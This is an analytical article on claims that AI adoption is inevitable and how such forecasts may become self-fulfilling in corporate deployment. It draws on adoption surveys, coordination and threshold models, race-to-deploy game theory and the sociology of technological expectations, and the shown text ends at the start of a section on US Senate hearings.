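# Claims that AI adoption is inevitable and their effect on corporate deployment

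## What it means to call AI adoption inevitable

Executives, software vendors and politicians often say that companies will adopt artificial intelligence (AI) whatever anyone decides. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at UMass Boston, writes in ThePrint's *AI dominance is not inevitable. The argument is both misleading and exaggerated* that advocates usually tell companies they will fall behind if they fail to build generative AI, which produces text or images on request, into their operations. He rejects the underlying argument, which he summarizes as "The technology will shape the future, whether you like it or not."

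An inevitability claim is a statement that firms will adopt AI whatever any firm decides, alone or with others. People make this forecast to the same firms whose behavior it predicts, and those firms may act differently if they believe it. The decision at stake is whether to deploy AI, which means using an AI system in a firm's products or work, as distinct from developing a model.

### Three claims under one word

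Someone who calls AI adoption inevitable may mean that laboratories will keep developing the technology, that most firms will eventually use it, or that the firm being addressed must use it now or fail. Speakers easily shift between these meanings, though only the third implies what the firm's board should do.

The existence of a technology does not show that most firms will use it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites research on computer vision, software that interprets images. That research found that even though the software worked, most potential deployments would not be worth the cost if firms had to build the models themselves. Ready-made models change that calculation, but adoption then depends on their price, not just on the technology existing.

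Even if most firms eventually use AI, adoption need not be urgent for each one. Yu and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Acemoglu and Lensman, in which gradual adoption is best when a new technology might cause a disaster, because those who wait learn from those who went first. That result concerns the economy as a whole, and a single firm whose rivals refuse to wait may reach a different conclusion. But it shows that a firm can be right to wait even if most firms will use AI eventually. Conversely, a software company may have to adopt quickly in an economy where most firms never do. The argument from general use to urgency also requires that adopters gain an advantage large enough, and soon enough, to ruin firms that hold back.

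### Self-fulfilling, correct and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes a fictional bank, the Last National Bank, which in 1932 is solvent and can quickly turn much of its money into cash. One Wednesday, days before the usual payday, factory workers queue at its counters because a rumour has spread that the bank cannot pay. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their savings, and the longer queues alarm others. By the close of Thursday the bank has collapsed, and the rumour that was false on Wednesday morning has become true.

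Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the originally false belief come true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. In an example very close to the present subject, two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's moves with "defensive" moves, both build up arms, and the expectation of war helps to cause one.

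A self-fulfilling prophecy and a correct forecast can look the same afterwards. Some banks fail because they were already insolvent, not because depositors panicked. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes the two cases by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. A teacher might think a pupil is gifted, teach her better, and see her do well. The belief caused the result if the pupil would have done badly had the teacher thought her mediocre and taught her worse, but not if she would have done well anyway.

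The same test applies to firms. Suppose someone forecasts that more than half the firms in an industry will use AI by a certain year, and 60% do. If 60% would have done so without the forecast, it was simply correct. If only 30% would have, it was self-fulfilling, meaning it came true because people believed it and acted on it. A self-defeating forecast fails because people believed it and acted on it. Merton mentioned this type in a footnote as the "suicidal prophecy". For example, 60% of the firms might have adopted AI without the forecast, but it leads so many to market themselves on human service that only 40% do. AI adoption could also be a mixed case. Perhaps 55% would have adopted it anyway, but 80% do because of the forecast. The forecast would have come true even if nobody had believed it, but belief in it added 25 percentage points to adoption.

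Merton requires that the belief behind a self-fulfilling prophecy be false at the outset. This condition works for a belief that a bank is insolvent, because an auditor can check the bank's books. It works less well for a prediction about 2030, because there is not yet any fact that could contradict it. Biggs noticed this general difficulty and speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", arbitrary because a different belief would have created a different reality. For AI adoption, the workable question is what firms would have done if they had not believed it was inevitable.

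Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved misread the order of cause and effect. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left, but they know this, so he counts it as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. A firm that adopts AI purely because it expects its rivals to, and knows that they reason the same way, resembles the drivers more than the depositors. The broader term "self-fulfilling forecast" applies whether or not the believers understand their part in the outcome.

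### Technological determinism, as theory and as excuse

Many inevitability claims rest on technological determinism, an older theory of history. *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2004) says the theory generally takes one of two forms: the belief that technology develops along a path intrinsic to itself, or the belief that technologies act on society in predictable, unavoidable ways. Most scholars of work and technology reject it. *New social relations of digital technology and the future of work* (Joyce, Umney and colleagues, 2023) argues that determinism overstates technology's influence on society and understates society's influence on technology. The paper adds that determinism draws attention away from how people change, work around or resist a system after it arrives. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible artificial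 intelligence at Umeå University, raised a similar objection about AI in an interview with Carnegie Council, arguing that technology reflects human decisions about what to build and who benefits.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks the scholars gave up too much. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he granted that technology by itself only opens a door, but argued that military and economic competition "forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must follow or lose resources to it. He thinks historians who study single decisions up close miss this pressure because it shows only over long periods. He compares them to scientists who study the waves made by wind and thrown stones, and who dismiss a colleague for noticing the tides.

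This is the missing premise about competition, and it is a serious one, but Dafoe's own cases show that competitive pressure can take a long time to force a change. Japan under the Tokugawa regime gave up firearms for roughly 200 years, until American steamships arrived in 1853. Britain kept its local power systems, which arguably suited its politics, until the cost became excessive around the Second World War. Dafoe says the pressure comes "eventually", but a board deciding on a purchase this quarter needs to know when. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, remarked that the sea had protected Japan. Calling AI adoption inevitable ignores the fact that some firms have similar protection, such as a licence or customers who rarely switch, while others compete on price every week.

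Managers also use determinism to justify their choices in public. Leonardi and Jackson collected nearly 250 news articles, along with speeches and press releases, about two mergers: the young network company Qwest with the telephone company US West, and AOL with Time Warner. Analysts criticised the $40 billion Qwest deal, saying the two companies had incompatible technologies and cultures. Qwest's officials often said that the successful telecommunications companies would be those that capitalised on technological change. Executives who talk this way can avoid taking responsibility for the choice, and they leave critics little to argue with. Leonardi and Jackson call this effect "discursive closure". Because they studied public statements, they could show how executives defended the mergers, but not whether the defence changed anyone's mind.

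Technological determinism as a theory of history is logically independent of its use as an excuse for corporate decisions. Dafoe may be right about technological change over centuries, but it would not follow that a particular insurer should let a particular system settle claims this spring. Leonardi and Jackson argue that the deterministic story can persuade people whether or not it is accurate.

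### From the claim to adoption and back

Suppose the insurer's directors hear at a conference that every insurer will soon settle claims with AI. If they believe it, they will expect their rivals to adopt AI. That expectation may influence them more than any opinion about the software, because in many markets a firm gains more from adopting, or loses more by not adopting, when others adopt, which economists call strategic complementarity. The directors decide to buy, and then demand less from the firm's internal review before deployment, which covers the business case, risk assessment, testing, and legal and staff consultation. Four months of testing can seem a waste if they think adoption is coming anyway. Once the system is live, the insurer announces it, and speakers at next year's conference can cite it as further evidence that every insurer will adopt AI.

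The hypothesis is that calling AI adoption inevitable shapes what a company believes others will do, and that this belief leads it to adopt AI with weaker internal review. Its visible adoption would then strengthen the original claim. Merton described this last step in 1948, when he wrote that the prophet cites the actual course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning.

Any of these five links can break. Directors may discount a forecast from someone with a product to sell, or believe it and still prefer to let rivals make the first mistakes. The general counsel may insist on a full review while everything else proceeds, in which case the claim has spread AI without making its deployment more careless. The launch may fail publicly and embarrass the next person who calls adoption inevitable. If each link held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold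 in about a third of cases.

### How many firms use AI

Reported adoption rates depend heavily on who is asked and what they are asked about. Yu and colleagues report the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses and add their own scoring of the annual reports that large listed companies file with the US securities regulator. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares its own survey of workers in the United States and six European countries with official surveys of firms. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany.

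| Who | What counts as use | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | Any business function, past two weeks | Late April 2026 | 19.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | Any business function | Late March 2026 | 35.3% | Yu and colleagues |
| S&P 500 firms | At production level or deeper | 2025 | 21% | Yu and colleagues |
| US firms | Producing goods or services | 2025 | 7% | Bick and colleagues |
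| EU firms | Producing goods or services | 2025 | 4% | Bick and colleagues |
| US workers | Generative AI for their job | January–February 2026 | 43% | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers in six European countries | Generative AI for their job | January–February 2026 | 32% | Bick and colleagues |
| German employees | Any AI tool, at least occasionally | July–December 2024 | 64% | Arntz and colleagues |

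Firm size explains part of the spread in adoption figures. A survey of firms counts a small plumbing business the same as a national bank, and small businesses, which adopt AI less, far outnumber large ones.

Survey wording also affects reported adoption rates. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked American firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and 10% said yes in its second October survey. In November it began asking about use in any business function. A speaker could compare that 10% with the 19.8% reported in April 2026 and claim that adoption doubled in six months, even though the two figures come from different questions. Under the old wording, the reported share rose by 4.0 percentage points in the year to October 2025. Bick and colleagues found that the share of European firms using AI for any business purpose was five times the share using it in production.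 They think even the new American question misses some use that the European survey captures.

Managers also report less AI use than workers do. Firm-level data for Germany show AI in use at between one in ten and one in four establishments, while almost two thirds of employees used AI tools. Arntz and colleagues attribute much of this gap to informal use. Only about a third of users had received their main AI tool from their employer. Most of the rest had found their own, and a manager who answers for the firm may not know about these tools or may not count them.

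AI use is also shallower than the headline shares suggest. Only 20% of the German employees used AI frequently. Yu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to score the AI-related paragraphs of each company's annual report from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of strategy and operations). For 2025, 11% of S&P 500 firms scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means production-level use with an expected financial result. Technology companies made up two thirds of the top-scoring group. The law forbids materially false statements in these filings, which should limit exaggeration, but managers still choose what to emphasize.

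AI adoption is rising in both the United States and Europe. The share of S&P 500 firms in the two highest categories was 5% in 2022, and adoption among European firms has more than doubled since 2023 after two flat years. But in April 2026, only 23.0% of American firms expected to be using AI within six months. The claim that most firms will use AI is therefore still a forecast on both continents.

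These surveys give mixed evidence on whether adoption proceeds "whatever anyone decides". Many workers in Germany used AI informally without waiting for a corporate decision, which lends the phrase some support. But Bick and colleagues found that workers use AI more where their employer encourages it and provides the tools. Differences in encouragement accounted for nearly all of the gap in use between American and European workers when added to a statistical comparison alongside occupation, industry and firm size. This is a correlation, and employers may encourage AI most where it is most useful, but it gives some reason to doubt that managers' choices hardly matter.

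### What adoption has returned so far

AI's growing usefulness is the main alternative to explanations in which talk drives adoption. If firms adopt AI because it is profitable, the claim that adoption is inevitable is a correct forecast rather than a cause of adoption.

Some of the evidence favours that reading. Workers told Bick and colleagues that AI saved them time, and the savings equal 2.3% of the working time of all American workers, including non-users, and 1.0% to 1.8% in the European countries. European industries with AI adoption 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 percentage points more cumulative productivity growth in the periods ending in 2024. The same calculation for 2015 to 2019 gave a small and statistically insignificant figure, which makes it less likely that industries with faster productivity growth simply adopted more AI. Bick and colleagues do not claim to have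 shown cause and effect. Still, their results supersede the evidence Eisikovits relied on, a July 2024 report in *The Economist* that AI had had almost no economic impact.

Results within individual firms are more mixed. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found a J-curve, in which performance dips after adoption and rises later. A one-standard-deviation increase in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined). Early adopters that survived grew faster over time, and younger plants did best. Older establishments bore much of the loss, and McElheran and colleagues trace about half of it to abandoning management practices that had worked well. These surveys predate generative AI, which is far cheaper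 for a firm to try than a factory system. But Yu and colleagues also find a J-curve in the profit margins of S&P 500 firms up to 2025, and no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee.

In *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction*, the management scholar Cappelli (2026) argues that the dip occurs because most of the cost comes at the start, when the tools are configured for a particular organisation, while the benefits are uncertain and arrive years later. He adds that academic colleagues found little benefit at three quarters of the public companies where they could trace the introduction of AI. This finding is reported second-hand in an opinion article, so it deserves less weight than the surveys.

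The J-curve makes it hard to tell whether firms adopt AI because it is useful or because they believe its adoption is inevitable. Biggs describes how economic historians handle the same problem with bank failures. They check whether a bank's finances and outside shocks predicted its collapse, and suspect a self-fulfilling panic only where these factors did not. One could similarly compare AI adoption with its returns and attribute to belief any adoption that the returns don't explain. But if even wise adoption loses money at first, a firm that adopts at a loss may be investing sensibly or following the crowd, and its accounts will look the same either way for some years.

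Average returns may also mislead the firms most likely to be swayed by claims of inevitability. McElheran and colleagues estimated a productivity loss of roughly 44% among businesses whose adoption depended on whether the plant had the necessary AI skills. They do not consider that figure typical, and a shortage of skills is not the same as a belief about rivals. But firms that adopt eagerly tend to be those already equipped to profit, so their results are a poor guide to what a hesitant firm will get if it adopts because it thinks it has no choice.

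## When a forecast of adoption can make itself true

Economists use a reaction function to describe how a firm's own adoption depends on the adoption it expects from its rivals. The shape of that function determines how much a forecast can change adoption, and for how long.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, worked out the general theory to explain why economies get stuck in slumps. Under strategic complementarity, each firm adopts more when it expects others to adopt more, so the reaction function slopes upward on a graph of actual against expected adoption. An equilibrium lies wherever the function crosses the 45-degree line, because actual adoption equals expected adoption there.

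### A claim that wears off

Suppose an industry's reaction function is a straight line, a = c + b·e, where e is the percentage of firms expected to adopt AI and a is the percentage that actually adopts it. c is the percentage that would adopt even if they expected no other firm to, and b measures how strongly firms respond to expectations. Let c be 12 and b be 0.7, close to the 0.704 that *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) estimated for robots in Italian firms. The industry is in equilibrium only when a equals e, which happens at 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 40%.

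Now a prominent consultant announces that 70% of firms will adopt, and everyone believes it. Adoption jumps to 12 + 0.7 × 70, which is 61%. The next year firms expect the 61% they have just observed, and 54.7% adopt, followed by 50.3% the year after. The gap between adoption and 40% shrinks by 30% a year, and by the tenth year it is less than one percentage point. The forecast was wrong, since adoption never reached 70%, but it still raised adoption by 21 percentage points in the first year.

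In this industry, only a forecast of 40% comes exactly true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied the general problem in 1954. *On the Predictability of Economic Events* (Jordan, 1980) restates it as whether any public prediction would prove correct if decision makers believed it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains Grunberg and Modigliani's answer. If the outcome is a function R of the published forecast P, a correct forecast is one for which P = R(P), and at least one exists as long as R is continuous and bounded. Finding it is harder, because the forecaster must know how far people will believe the announcement. The result reassures honest forecasters that a public forecast can be correct, but it doesn't mean a salesman can make any number come true by announcing it.

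The drift back to 40% assumes that firms can withdraw. A firm can cancel a software subscription in a month, but one that has dismissed its claims handlers must recruit and train new ones. If no firm can undo its adoption, the industry stays at 61%, even though only 54.7% would choose AI afresh in the second year. One year of mistaken belief would then have raised adoption permanently by 21 points. Adoption also stays at 61% if the consultant predicts every year that it will soon reach 70%, for as long as firms trust that forecast over last year's count.

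A claim may also raise c by convincing firms that AI is worth having whatever their rivals do. If c rises by 3 points, from 12 to 15, the resting point rises by 10, from 40% to 50%. Cooper and John call this amplification a multiplier. It equals 1 ÷ (1 − b), here about 3.3, because each firm's extra adoption prompts more from the others. The gain lasts as long as firms keep their higher opinion of AI.

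### Tipping points

Cooper and John show that strategic complementarity can give an industry more than one equilibrium only if the reaction function has a slope of at least 1 somewhere, meaning that firms respond at least one-for-one to what they expect of others. An equilibrium where the slope exceeds 1 is an unstable tipping point. If expected adoption rises slightly above it, actual adoption rises by more, which raises expectations again.

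The simplest model of a self-fulfilling forecast gives each firm a threshold. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a threshold as the number or proportion of others who must make a choice before a given person makes it too. Suppose 20% of firms adopt AI regardless, 60% adopt only if they expect at least half of all firms to, and 20% never adopt. If everyone believes a forecast of 20%, only the first group adopts and the forecast is correct. If everyone believes a forecast of 80%, the second group adopts as well, and that forecast is correct too. The software, prices and firms are the same in both cases, so in this example the forecast can determine how many firms adopt.

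An inaccurate forecast can have the same effect. A forecast of 60% also produces 80% adoption, because it raises expectations past the 50% tipping point. The forecast also doesn't have to persuade every firm. If it persuades half of the conditional firms, adoption reaches 50% (20% + 30%), and the remaining conditional firms see this and adopt the following year. If it persuades only a third, adoption stops at 40%, and the persuaded firms have reason to regret their choice.

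Where the industry starts also matters. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* contrasts the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that several equilibria could exist, with Granovetter, who asked which one a group would reach from zero. In the example, an industry starting from zero stops at 20%. An outcome of 80% is also possible, but firms will never reach it if they look only at what others have already done. They can reach it in one step if they believe a forecast of it.

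Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". He finds that where nearly everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast may be possible even though a correct private one is not. An analyst who kept her forecast for the threshold industry private could not tell from the industry's prices and products alone whether adoption would end at 20% or 80%. If she announced 80%, she could bring that outcome about, as long as companies believed her.

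The example depends heavily on 60% of firms sharing the same threshold. If their thresholds were instead spread evenly between 20% and 80%, the reaction function would lie along the 45-degree line over that range, and any forecast within it would come true if believed. If the thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the function would be a = 20 + 0.6e, with a single resting point at 50%. A forecast of 80% would then produce 68% adoption, which would fade like the consultant's forecast.

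Firms differ a great deal in size, customers and skills, so their thresholds probably differ too, and fading is the better default assumption. But thresholds could still cluster where firms face the same constraint, for example if a few large clients would all start demanding AI-based service once half their suppliers offered it. An industry can then have a tipping point even if the average slope is below 1. In the original threshold example, which has a tipping point, actual adoption rises from 20% to 80% as expected adoption rises from 0% to 100%, an average slope of 0.6.

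### When expectations matter and when they don't

In two recent models of AI and employment, firms that replace workers with AI reduce those workers' spending, and therefore other firms' sales. The two models reach different conclusions about expectations.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find a prisoner's dilemma in automation, where each firm does best by automating but all are worse off when all do it. Suppose automating a task saves a firm $3 but reduces customer spending by $5, and ten firms share that loss equally. The firm loses only 50 cents in sales, so it gains $2.50 by automating, whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each saves $3 but loses $5 in sales, and ends up $2 worse off. A firm that held back alone would save nothing and still lose $4.50 from the other nine firms' automation.

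If firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, a claim that AI adoption is inevitable does not affect whether they automate. After the payments company Block cut nearly half its workforce in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. His prediction could come true without having influenced anyone. Promises to hold back would be equally ineffective, because a firm gains by automating even if it trusts its rivals to keep their word. Inevitability claims could still matter indirectly, by discouraging legislators from passing the automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend.

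*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a coordination game, in which each firm's best choice depends on what other firms choose. The firms are local businesses, such as law practices and design studios, that all already have AI. Each can keep a team of specialists working with the model or let the model take over much of the team's work. Keeping the team leaves the firm with more of each dollar of sales, but it must pay salaries even when business is slow, whereas AI fees rise and fall with the number of jobs. A team therefore pays for itself only in a large market, and the market is large only if other firms keep paying their own specialists, who spend their wages locally.

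The coordination case has two stable outcomes, one in which all firms keep their teams and one in which all automate. Every firm earns more if all keep their teams, but none would gain by rebuilding a team alone after the others had automated. Cooper and John give the general rule that when each player's action harms the others, all players prefer the equilibrium with less of that action. A claim that automation is inevitable could therefore lead all these firms to automate, even though each would prefer that none did.

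The two models treat costs differently. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, rivals' automation reduces a firm's sales but does not change what it saves by automating. In Banerjee and Wang's, a smaller market makes a salaried team harder to afford, so rivals' automation changes whether automating is the better choice. To judge whether talk of inevitability matters in an industry, one therefore has to know whether a firm's gain from adopting depends on how many others adopt. Showing that widespread adoption would hurt everyone is not enough, because that is true in both models.

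Expectations also matter only if firms look ahead. In the coordination case, firms reorganize at random intervals. If they consider only current profits, the share of firms that still have teams determines the outcome. If they look ahead, either outcome can follow from a range of starting shares, depending on what firms expect. In the simplest version, with no cost of switching, the range runs from x − k(1 − x) to x + kx, where x is the tipping point and k is the rate at which firms reorganize divided by the sum of that rate and the annual discount rate. Suppose the tipping point is 50% and the discount rate is 5%. If firms reorganize every two years on average, either outcome is possible from any starting share between about 5% and 95%. If they reorganize every twenty years, the range narrows to between 25% and 75%.

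Banerjee and Wang also report a result that weakens the argument that talk can change what firms do. When they add random, publicly visible changes in profitability to a simple version of the model, almost every sequence of changes leads to a single equilibrium path. If firms reorganize very often, they keep their teams when the tipping point is below 50% and automate when it is above. Expectations still matter, but firms can work out from the economics what to expect, so a speech gives them no reason to expect anything else. This result requires every firm to reason correctly about what all the others will do for years ahead. Directors who form their view of the industry at a conference may not reason this way, so the claim that adoption is inevitable could still influence them.

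### The race to be first

Competition sometimes rewards being ahead of rivals rather than just having the technology. One extension of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model lets AI raise a firm's output as well as cut its costs. Each firm hopes to gain market share by automating more than its rivals, but when all automate equally, the gains cancel out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place.

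A race to be first adds the question of timing. Suppose two insurers are preparing AI systems to compete for new customers worth $10 million. If they launch together, they split the customers. If one launches earlier, it takes them all, and the other has to spend $3 million winning back its own clients. An insurer can launch earlier by skipping most of its testing, but then it should expect $6 million in wrong settlements and lawsuits. Its expected result, in millions of dollars, is:

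| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer tests fully | 5 | −3 |
| Insurer rushes | 4 | −1 |

Each insurer prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do, test or rush. Rushing becomes the better choice once an insurer puts the chance of its rival rushing above one in three. A speaker who persuades each board that the other insurer is about to launch can therefore turn a gain of $5 million each into a loss of $1 million each. Both insurers adopt AI in every cell of the table, so the forecast of adoption is correct whatever they choose, and the claim changes only how much they test first.

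If the expected cost of skipping tests falls to $4 million, rushing earns $6 million against a rival that tests and $1 million against a rival that rushes. Rushing is now the better choice in either case, so the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma and the claim of inevitability again does not affect either firm's choice. The claim can also discourage adoption. If a late launch would earn nothing, a firm convinced that it has already lost to a faster rival may stay out, and a forecast that everyone will adopt then makes universal adoption less likely.

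### Competing with rivals and learning from them

A firm may adopt a technology because its rivals' adoption would otherwise leave it behind, or because their adoption suggests that the technology works. *Innovation without borders*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, calls these the competition channel and the learning channel. A monopolist has no rivals, but it can still learn from firms in other markets.

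Baumann and colleagues put both channels into one reaction function. Leaving foreign firms aside, a firm's investment equals (1 − λ) times the return it expects from AI, plus λ times e, the investment it expects from others. With λ at 0.7 and an expected return of 40, this is the same line as before, 12 + 0.7e. News that rivals are investing can raise the expected return as well as e. Baumann and colleagues assume that λ is below 1, which helps to guarantee a single equilibrium, so their model cannot show whether tipping points exist.

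The distinction matters because mistakes that spread only through learning from others seem to correct themselves. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) considers people choosing in turn between a worse and a better option after seeing what others chose. The worse option stays popular only if, at some point, people choose it at least as often as their predecessors did. Suppose 15% of people would choose it on their own, but 95% of the early choosers pick it. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's choices, 55% of them will choose it. The next group then sees a smaller majority, so a smaller share of them chooses the worse option.

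van de Rijt reanalysed six experimental studies and found this pattern in each. In Solomon Asch's famous experiments on conformity, 37% of answers followed a unanimous group in misjudging the length of a line. When a single other person gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9%. In Salganik and Watts's *Leading the Herd astray*, 12,207 people used an online music market in which the researchers had inverted the songs' true popularity. False popularity became real for most songs, but van de Rijt found that the market had largely corrected its errors by the end and still seemed to be improving.

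These results apply only partly to AI adoption. A listener can judge a song in three minutes, whereas a firm may wait years to learn whether an AI system has paid off, so errors about AI should take longer to correct. Van de Rijt also excludes cases in which an option becomes more valuable because others have chosen it. In the competition channel, rivals' adoption changes what a firm stands to lose, even if those rivals adopted for bad reasons. Experience should eventually correct a false belief that AI works well, but it may not correct a false belief that rivals will adopt, because that belief can become true.

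### Why matching adoption proves little

Suppose eight of the ten insurers in a city buy AI systems within a year of one another. They may have influenced each other, or they may all have responded to the same change, such as a halved price, a better product or a new government tax credit. Even if they did influence each other, a researcher could not tell from the purchases alone who influenced whom. Cullen and colleagues explain that these two problems, common shocks and simultaneous decisions, have made strategic complementarity very hard to measure outside the laboratory.

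One remedy is to find something that changes one firm's adoption without directly affecting its rivals. Cullen and colleagues cite research on electronic medical records in American hospitals that used events in other markets where the same hospital chains operate. If a chain's experience in one city leads its hospital in another city to adopt, a change among that hospital's local competitors is more likely to be a reaction to the adoption itself.

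Researchers can also change firms' beliefs at random. Cullen and colleagues asked firms how many of their competitors used AI or robots, then told a random half of the firms the measured share. They then asked all the firms what they expected competitors to do and what they planned to do themselves. In the researchers' example, two firms both underestimate competitors' adoption by 10 percentage points, and only one is told the measured share. The informed firm raises its estimate by 8 points more than the other, and its probability of adopting is 6 points higher. The slope is 6 divided by 8, so each additional point of expected competitor adoption raises a firm's own probability of adopting by 0.75 points. Because chance decided which firm received the information, a price cut or a better product cannot explain the difference.

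This design measures how firms respond to beliefs about rivals, which is one link in the argument. But the firms received a statistic about the recent past, and they may be more sceptical of a vendor's forecast. They also may not carry out the plans they reported.

The ideal test of whether a claim of inevitability was self-fulfilling would expose randomly chosen industries or regions to it and compare their adoption with the rest. If adoption were equally high in both groups, the claim might have been a correct forecast, but it would not have caused the adoption. Randomizing among firms in the same industry would understate the effect, because firms that heard the claim would influence those that did not.

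Without such an experiment, analysts could predict each industry's adoption from prices, product quality and firms' skills, and keep their predictions private. If adoption matched the predictions, belief in the public claim probably added little. If adoption consistently exceeded them where the claim had spread most, belief would be a plausible cause. A fall in adoption after a well-known forecaster lost credibility would also suggest that belief mattered, especially if the fall occurred among firms that could cancel cheaply.

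A rise in adoption after a forecast is weaker evidence than it seems that the forecast caused the rise. A software vendor may predict a surge because it has already seen the orders, and that surge would have happened without the prediction. To measure a forecast's effect, researchers need cases where its spread was unrelated to what the forecaster knew. For example, if a strike cancelled an industry conference where such forecasts are presented in one region but not in another, they could compare what firms in the two regions bought the following year.

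## Who says adoption is inevitable and how the claim spreads

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about a technology's future change what people do in the present. Their work suggests how a company can come to treat a prediction about AI as a task it must carry out, well before anyone knows whether the prediction is correct.

### From promise to requirement

*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) argued that people convert promises about a technology into requirements. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes the steps. Someone offers a vague picture of what a technology could do. People who take it seriously work out which functions the technology would need, and that list justifies a budget and a project. The project gives them a protected space to work in before they have results. Several rounds of this may narrow the gap between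 the promise and the technology, but sometimes they don't.

An insurer could go through the same steps. Suppose a supplier tells the insurer's directors that AI will soon halve the cost of settling claims. The directors set aside money to explore the idea, and the person they appoint to spend it sets a target for the share of claims that AI will handle. By the second year, managers who miss the target have to explain why, even though nobody has to justify the target itself.

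Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* describes how several options narrow to a single promise, which then turns into requirements and finally into a necessity. A promise attracts more support if it addresses a problem that people already consider urgent, and if they trust whoever makes it. Its promoters also have to rule out the alternatives. Molecular biologists who promoted genetically modified crops, for example, presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Urgency then shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants to wait. In 2004 a senior official at the US Commerce Department listed the diseases and shortages that nanotechnology might end, and asked "how can a choice to halt be anything other than unethical?"

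Claims that a technology is inevitable can later become partly true. Joly points out that technologies often improve because people use them, while options without early funding die out. For example, agricultural researchers invested heavily in genetically modified plants, and ecological farming methods lost out. Afterwards, nobody can show which path would have been better.

A name can help promises about a technology spread. Van Lente and Arie Rip traced the rise of membrane technology, the use of thin barriers to filter liquids and separate gases, in a 1998 study subtitled "From Rhetorics to Social Reality". Borup and Konrad describe how "nanotechnology" became a single heading for existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry, which some scientists found limiting. "AI" is an equally broad label. It covers both a fraud-detection model and a chatbot, so two firms can follow the same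 instruction to "adopt AI" by buying products with almost nothing in common.

People may make bolder promises about a technology when their funding depends on public support. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) describes a study by Ulrike Felt of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductivity between 1987 and 1989. Newspapers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, where an IBM laboratory had made an important discovery, wrote mostly about technical details. American newspapers wrote about technological dreams and competition with Japan. American universities knew their funding depended on public support, and scientists could use press coverage to negotiate for money. National newspapers differ in other ways too, but it is hard to explain the bolder American promises by the discovery alone, since the physics was the same in all four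 countries.

The cycle does not always finish. Audétat notes that some technologies keep receiving money without delivering, as if the obligation could be put off forever, while others produce results and still lose their investors.

### Developers and politicians

*The Power of Inevitability* (Nieborg, Karppi and boyd, 2025) examines 44 texts by and about OpenAI, including blog posts, interviews, testimony and leaked emails, to find out what the company gains by treating advanced AI as inevitable. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They added that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even that might fail. In January 2025 the company estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects, and predicted that whatever the United States failed to attract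 would go to projects backed by China. Nieborg and colleagues conclude that OpenAI presents itself as both the creator and the gatekeeper of the coming technology, which helps it influence the rules.

Both statements treat the technology's arrival as settled and leave open only who will control it or profit from it. Governments argue the same way. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, quotes an American executive order of January 2025 declaring that the country must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". It also cites research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that the official AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive. A government that presents AI this way can still take credit for leading, and can describe regulation as an obstacle. Once it has spent money on the strategy,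 it also needs the promised returns.

Company directors hear a commercial version of the claim, that every insurer will use AI and the only open question is which insurers will survive. The claim also benefits executives who have already acted. When Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would soon follow Block in cutting staff, he made his decision look like an early example of a general trend.

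### The Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed the 15 hours of recordings from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the 21 witnesses by affiliation, sorted short passages by theme, and wrote memos on the understandings of AI that the speakers shared. Three stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that AI is inevitable, and that American AI serves American values.

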